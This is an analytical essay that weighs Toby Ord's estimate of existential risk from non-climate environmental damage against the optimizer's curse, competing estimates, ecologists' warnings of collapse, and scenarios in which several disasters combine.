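Suppose ten dangers each have a true risk of 1 in 10,000. Someone estimates them all and is equally likely to get each one right, ten times too high or ten times too low. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%. The highest estimate will therefore almost always be 1 in 1,000, even though the person has no general tendency to exaggerate.

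titotal simulated the same process with 100 threats and larger errors. In the simulation, small risks were far more common than large ones, and about two-thirds of the estimates fell within a factor of 100 of the truth. The threat that came out on top was overestimated by a median factor of more than 50,000. With only ten threats the factor was about 1,000. Reducing the typical error from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 made the exaggeration roughly a hundred times smaller.

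Other environmental damage is exactly in the middle of Ord's table of eleven separate dangers, sharing fifth place with nuclear war and climate change. Errors in the middle of a ranking largely cancel out. In the example with ten dangers, the estimates ranked fifth and sixth are usually correct.

Ord plainly didn't choose the rows of his table just for their high estimates, since it includes stellar explosions at 1 in a billion. Almost anyone would also list environmental damage as a danger before putting a number on it. If Ord had instead considered 100 dangers and published only the highest eleven, the sixth-highest estimate would typically be about 1,000 times too high with titotal's settings. Correcting for that would reduce the environmental risk to something like 1 in a million.

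In the discussion *Given the optimizer's cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?*, a commenter criticised titotal's model for assuming that almost no threats have a high true probability and for not letting the estimator learn from evidence. The commenter agreed that single estimates of speculative, unresearched dangers may well be inflated. Ord's environmental estimate fits that description only in part, since scientists have studied ecosystems closely but not whether damage to them could end civilisation. Ord may also have already lowered his first guess to allow for error, in which case correcting it again would count the same doubt twice.

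### Other numerical estimates

Aird's database, last updated in May 2020, contains one other direct estimate of this risk, which is higher than Ord's. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance of "infinite impact" from an ecological catastrophe within 100 years at 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Infinite impact means that all human life ends or civilisation collapses and never recovers, which is close to Ord's definition but leaves out a permanent dystopia. Aird took the number from a review by Simon Beard and colleagues and had not read the original report.

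Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.5% figure is 50 times their estimate for climate change and 100 times the one for nuclear war. Of their estimates in the database, only the one for artificial intelligence, at 0–10%, could be higher. The optimizer's curse is therefore a better reason to doubt their 0.5% than Ord's 0.1%.

Two more entries concern a 10% shortfall in agriculture, which could result from environmental damage or other causes. In 2018 David Denkenberger of ALLFED, an organisation that plans for feeding people after disasters, estimated that the risk of such a shortfall reduces humanity's long-term potential by 0.15% per year. Anders Sandberg adapted the same model and got about 0.00023% per year. Over a century these come to roughly 14% and 0.02%, on either side of Ord's 0.1%. However, they measure an expected loss of potential, which can include both partial and complete losses.

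Halstead comes closest to offering a lower estimate, but his is for climate change. His best guess for the indirect existential risk from climate change, mainly through war between great powers, is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. Someone who accepted that best guess, and shared Aird's suspicion that other environmental damage is less dangerous than climate change, would conclude that Ord's estimate is at least a hundred times too high.

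## The case that the risk is higher or cannot be given as one number

Many ecologists are gloomier than Ord about the coming century, but they rarely give a probability that humanity will permanently lose its potential. Most of their warnings concern the collapse of civilisation or suffering on a huge scale, and either could happen without an existential catastrophe. Luke Kemp instead objects that nobody knows enough to justify a precise figure.

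### Warnings of collapse

Decades after Paul Ehrlich's famine forecasts failed, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2013) wrote in *Can a Collapse of Global Civilization be Avoided?* that, for the first time, a global collapse "appears likely". By collapse they meant a loss of social, political and economic complexity, usually with a steep fall in population. They blamed overpopulation, overconsumption by the rich and poor choices of technology, and thought dramatic cultural change offered the main hope of avoiding it.

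In *Why a collapse of global civilization will be avoided* (2013), the Cambridge engineer Michael Kelly replied that human ingenuity had prevented earlier prophecies about food, coal and oil from coming true. In *Future collapse* (2013), the Ehrlichs answered that some 850 million people were seriously undernourished, compared with a total world population of about 1 billion in Malthus's day. They accepted that existing harvests could feed everyone if people shared them equally, but saw no prospect of that.

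Neither side shows much about existential risk. About 12% of the world's population was hungry, which is enormous suffering but not a collapse. Kelly's examples mostly involve people finding more of a resource or replacing it, as oil replaced coal, but it is harder to see what would replace the rainfall that a large forest generates.

The Ehrlichs also contributed to *Underestimating the Challenges of Avoiding a Ghastly Future* (2021), in which the ecologist Corey Bradshaw and colleagues predict mass extinction, declining health, mass migration and conflict over resources this century. They calculate that people used 73% of what the Earth could regenerate in 1960 and 170% in 2016. Some of their other figures are less secure. For example, they say that less than 15% of the wetland area that existed 300 years ago remains, but Etienne Fluet-Chouinard and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the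 world had lost only about 21% since 1700.

Bradshaw and colleagues' political argument is more of a challenge to Ord. His estimates allow for near misses frightening people into action, whereas Bradshaw and colleagues expect refugees and shortages to strengthen extreme politics and weaken international cooperation. Governments had already missed all the biodiversity targets they set for 2020. If Bradshaw and colleagues are right, Ord overestimates how well humanity will respond. But they don't predict extinction, and they think even major catastrophes in the near future would probably not change the path of population growth until well into the 22nd century.

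Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, argued in a 2016 article for Common Dreams that biodiversity loss is a "conflict multiplier". Torres reasoned that as land and resources dwindle, governments and armed groups become more desperate and more likely to use nuclear weapons or other dangerous technology. Torres also feared a sudden, irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem, citing a 2012 paper in *Nature* by more than twenty scientists. Barry Brook and colleagues argued against this possibility in 2013, saying that the continents are only loosely connected and that their ecosystems respond differently to the same pressures. Torres wrote that civilisation would be "doomed" if the environment imploded, but gave no probability and did not discuss whether survivors could rebuild.

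*Deforestation and world population sustainability* (2020) gives civilisation less than a 10% chance of surviving in the most optimistic scenario, with an irreversible collapse typically two to four decades away. Taken at face value, this implies a risk about 900 times Ord's estimate. But the model holds the rates of population growth and deforestation constant, which the paper calls "a rough approximation". Population growth has been slowing since 1968, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reports that deforestation has slowed since the 1990s.

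### From collapse to permanent loss

To compare a warning of collapse with Ord's estimate, one can multiply the chance of collapse by the chance that humanity would never recover. Suppose there is a 10% chance of ecological collapse this century and a 1% chance that such a collapse would be permanent:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

That is Ord's figure. If the chance of never recovering were 10%, the existential risk would be 1 in 100. Extinction counts here as one way of never recovering. The numbers in the following table are illustrations, not estimates.

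| Chance of ecological collapse this century | 0.1% chance of no recovery | 1% chance of no recovery | 10% chance of no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |

The Ehrlichs and Ord could therefore both be right. If "likely" means a chance of at least 50%, Ord's figure implies that at most about one such collapse in 500 would be permanent. Someone who agrees with the Ehrlichs about collapse but thinks recovery is less certain than that should put the risk above 1 in 1,000.

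History offers some evidence about recovery. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp writes that droughts and small shifts in climate seem to have contributed to the end of dozens of empires and kingdoms, including the Khmer and Western Roman empires. People later built new states in many of the same places. Suppose there were thirty such collapses and all ended in recovery. If each had a 1% chance of being permanent, the chance of thirty recoveries would be 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 5% each, it would still be 21%. Such a record would make a very high failure rate implausible, but it would be weak evidence for choosing between 1% and 5%. These collapses were also regional, so survivors could trade with neighbours or learn from them.

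A worldwide ecological collapse might be harder to recover from than other disasters. Soot from a nuclear war would clear from the sky within years, but extinct species would not return, and survivors would have less of the easily mined coal and oil that powered the first industrial revolution. But a much smaller population would put less pressure on the land, and Wagner's devastated sites tended to recover within decades. Anyone who finds the whole table plausible has a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20, far wider than Ord's factor of 3 in either direction.

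### Kemp's objections to the estimate

Kemp criticizes Ord's estimate for climate change, which is also 1 in 1,000, but most of his reasoning applies to other environmental damage too. He calls Ord's definition of existential risk unworkable because what counts as humanity's potential depends on one's values. Ord proposes that people first make the world safe and then decide what to do with the future in a "Long Reflection", which Kemp describes as a worldwide philosophical conversation lasting centuries. Kemp finds this paradoxical because people would have to protect humanity's potential before they could define it.

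This matters little for extinction, which would end humanity's potential under almost any definition of it, but it matters more for outcomes short of extinction. Kemp points out that under an older definition, which equates potential with reaching technological maturity, a society that permanently limited its economy to stay within ecological limits would count as an existential catastrophe. Ord's definition doesn't imply this, but doesn't clearly rule it out. Two people could therefore agree about every physical effect of environmental damage and still disagree about how much of it to count in Ord's estimate.

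Kemp also argues that Ord answers the wrong question and gives too little weight to the indirect effects of warming. Ord roughly estimates the direct effects and concludes that parts of the Earth would remain habitable, but people could still die out on a habitable planet through war, disease or the failure of the institutions that feed them. The same criticism applies to Wagner's count of the species people need, because people might not survive the upheaval even if enough species remained to support them.

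Finally, he calls using a precise figure "largely baseless", noting that even the best forecasters of world events have little accuracy beyond a year. This is a strong reason to distrust the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 300, but a weaker reason to give no probability at all, because governments have to decide how much to spend on each danger even if no one can forecast it well.

Kemp says "we do not know" whether ecological disruption could end in human extinction, and he says the same of every other suspected cause. Still, he thinks climate and ecological crises have one of the most worrying profiles, given their role in past mass extinctions and periods of turmoil. He also thinks people are far less likely to extinguish all life than to extinguish themselves. Since Kemp does judge relative likelihood, he and Ord disagree more about how exact such judgements can be than about whether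 they are possible.

### How disasters could combine

"No single hazard is an existential risk," Kemp writes. He illustrates this with Caracol, a Maya city-state that went through two similar droughts. It showed few signs of trouble during the first, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference seems to have been that war and inequality were already dividing the city by the second drought.

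He then imagines how humanity might end. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C, partly because the climate proved more sensitive than scientists expected and partly because machine learning used so much energy. After a hurricane devastates New York, NATO starts spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The spraying raises international tensions, a nuclear war breaks out, and the resulting nuclear winter disables the spraying system. When the skies clear, the warming that the spraying had held back arrives within decades.

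A few billion people are still alive at this point. Acidification and the loss of marine life have depleted the fisheries they might have turned to, migrating animals spread new diseases, and a modified smallpox virus has escaped from an evacuated laboratory. The survivors can't restart the spraying, and the remaining fossil fuels take too much energy to extract. The last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand, malnourished and scarred by smallpox.

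Kemp calls the story speculative. Each added detail makes this exact sequence less likely, so the story can't be used to estimate a probability. It does give a possible answer to Ord's question of how a disaster would reach everyone. Ecological damage wouldn't have to be global if it helped start a global war and then left the survivors with less to live on.

Kareiva and Carranza (2018), in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, also see combinations as the main danger. In their example, a heatwave in India in 2012 raised demand for air conditioning and irrigation until the power grid failed, leaving more than 600 million people without electricity. A measure that normally saves lives had made the grid more vulnerable. They also worry about feedback loops, in which damage causes more damage. The London smog of 1952 killed about 12,000 people and quickly led to pollution controls. Warming,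 by contrast, dries out forests, which then burn and release carbon that adds to the warming long before most people feel the harm.

Kareiva and Carranza assess the planetary boundaries, nine proposed limits on human pressure on the Earth beyond which the risk of large-scale change rises. They conclude that climate change, freshwater use and ocean acidification could pose existential risks, because all three involve feedbacks and delays, affect one another and threaten food or water. They doubt that biodiversity loss, land use, chemical pollution, airborne particles or excess nitrogen and phosphorus could. They see no clear way that losing even half of all species would end civilisation, since species from elsewhere often replace those lost locally.

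Kareiva and Carranza's argument gives little support to a higher figure than Ord's for environmental damage. Of the three boundaries that worry them, only freshwater use clearly belongs in that category. Ord estimates the risk from climate change separately, and ocean acidification has the same cause, carbon dioxide. They also use "existential" for the end of civilisation as we know it, even in one region, which is a much lower bar than Ord's, and they still call the probability of an apocalypse "vanishingly small".

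The Global Challenges Foundation's *Ecological Collapse* (2026) reports, citing a 2025 assessment, that humanity has exceeded seven of the nine boundaries. In 2023 the count was six, and the seventh is ocean acidification. Humanity has therefore now crossed all three boundaries that Kareiva and Carranza consider most dangerous. The boundaries are warning lines, so crossing them doesn't mean that a catastrophe has begun. Kareiva and Carranza also found little evidence that the proposed limits for carbon dioxide and species loss coincide with real thresholds.

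The foundation warns that crossing several thresholds could cause the rapid collapse of most of the world's ecosystems and compromise the biosphere's ability to support human life. That outcome is directly relevant to extinction risk, but the foundation gives no probability for it. Its main historical example is a case of severe regional harm. The Aral Sea shrank by 90% after farmers diverted its water, with terrible consequences for the people around it.

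The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) concludes with high confidence that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse, meaning an irreversible loss of function. It gives a "realistic possibility", or a chance of roughly 40% to 50%, that coral reefs in South East Asia and the northern boreal forests will start to collapse from 2030, and rainforests and mangroves from 2050, though it has low confidence in this timing. The Amazon has lost about 17% of its forest, and the assessment puts the likely threshold for its collapse at 20% to 25% when combined with warming and fires.

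These collapses could be slow. The officials expect the Amazon's transition to take 50 to 100 years, so one that began in 2050 might not finish until 2150. But they also think several ecosystems would probably collapse at about the same time, because the same pressures affect them all. That would make Wagner's evidence of damaged places recovering beside healthy ones less reassuring.

The officials assessed a reasonable worst case rather than forecasting what will probably happen. Their key judgements concern failing harvests, migration, conflict and Britain's ability to feed itself. Those would be lesser catastrophes in Ord's terms, although a conflict might escalate beyond that. Ares, Morter and Bolton (2026) note in *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security*, a briefing for MPs, that *The Times* reported on a longer internal version. According to the newspaper,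 this version warned of rising tensions between China, India and Pakistan "potentially leading to nuclear war". The government declined to comment on the newspaper's report and has stressed that the published assessment is "not a prediction".

### Which row includes a war over food or water

Ord can answer the charge that he neglects indirect harm by pointing to his existential risk factors. But his table has no row for these factors, so a nuclear war over failing harvests would most naturally go in the nuclear row.

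Ord may have counted such a war twice or left it out. Suppose that conflicts over food and water account for one percentage point of his 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. With his 2% chance that the war would be an existential catastrophe, those conflicts contribute 0.02 percentage points to his estimate of nuclear risk. If he also included them in his 1 in 1,000 for environmental damage, he counted them twice. He would instead have left them out if he based the nuclear figure on today's rivalries and the environmental figure on direct harm alone. He gives no breakdown of the environmental figure that would show which he did.

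Larger effects could make the environmental row a poor guide to how much environmental damage matters. The numbers below are again illustrations, and they start from Ord's figures for nuclear war.

| Effect of environmental damage | Chance of nuclear war | Chance that the war ends humanity's potential | Existential risk from nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further effect | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Makes war twice as likely | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
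| Also makes recovery harder | 10% | 4% | 0.4% |

In the last case, environmental damage adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk in the nuclear row, three times the 0.1 percent in its own row. Reducing the damage would then be far more valuable than Ord's 1 in 1,000 implies, even if that figure were exactly right for direct harm.

A better measure would be how far total risk would fall without environmental damage, which is the question Ord asks about great-power war. But such reductions can't replace the rows of the table, because they overlap. In Kemp's story, humanity might have survived if any one of the warming, the war or the smallpox had been absent. If so, each would account for the whole catastrophe, and their shares would add up to 300%.
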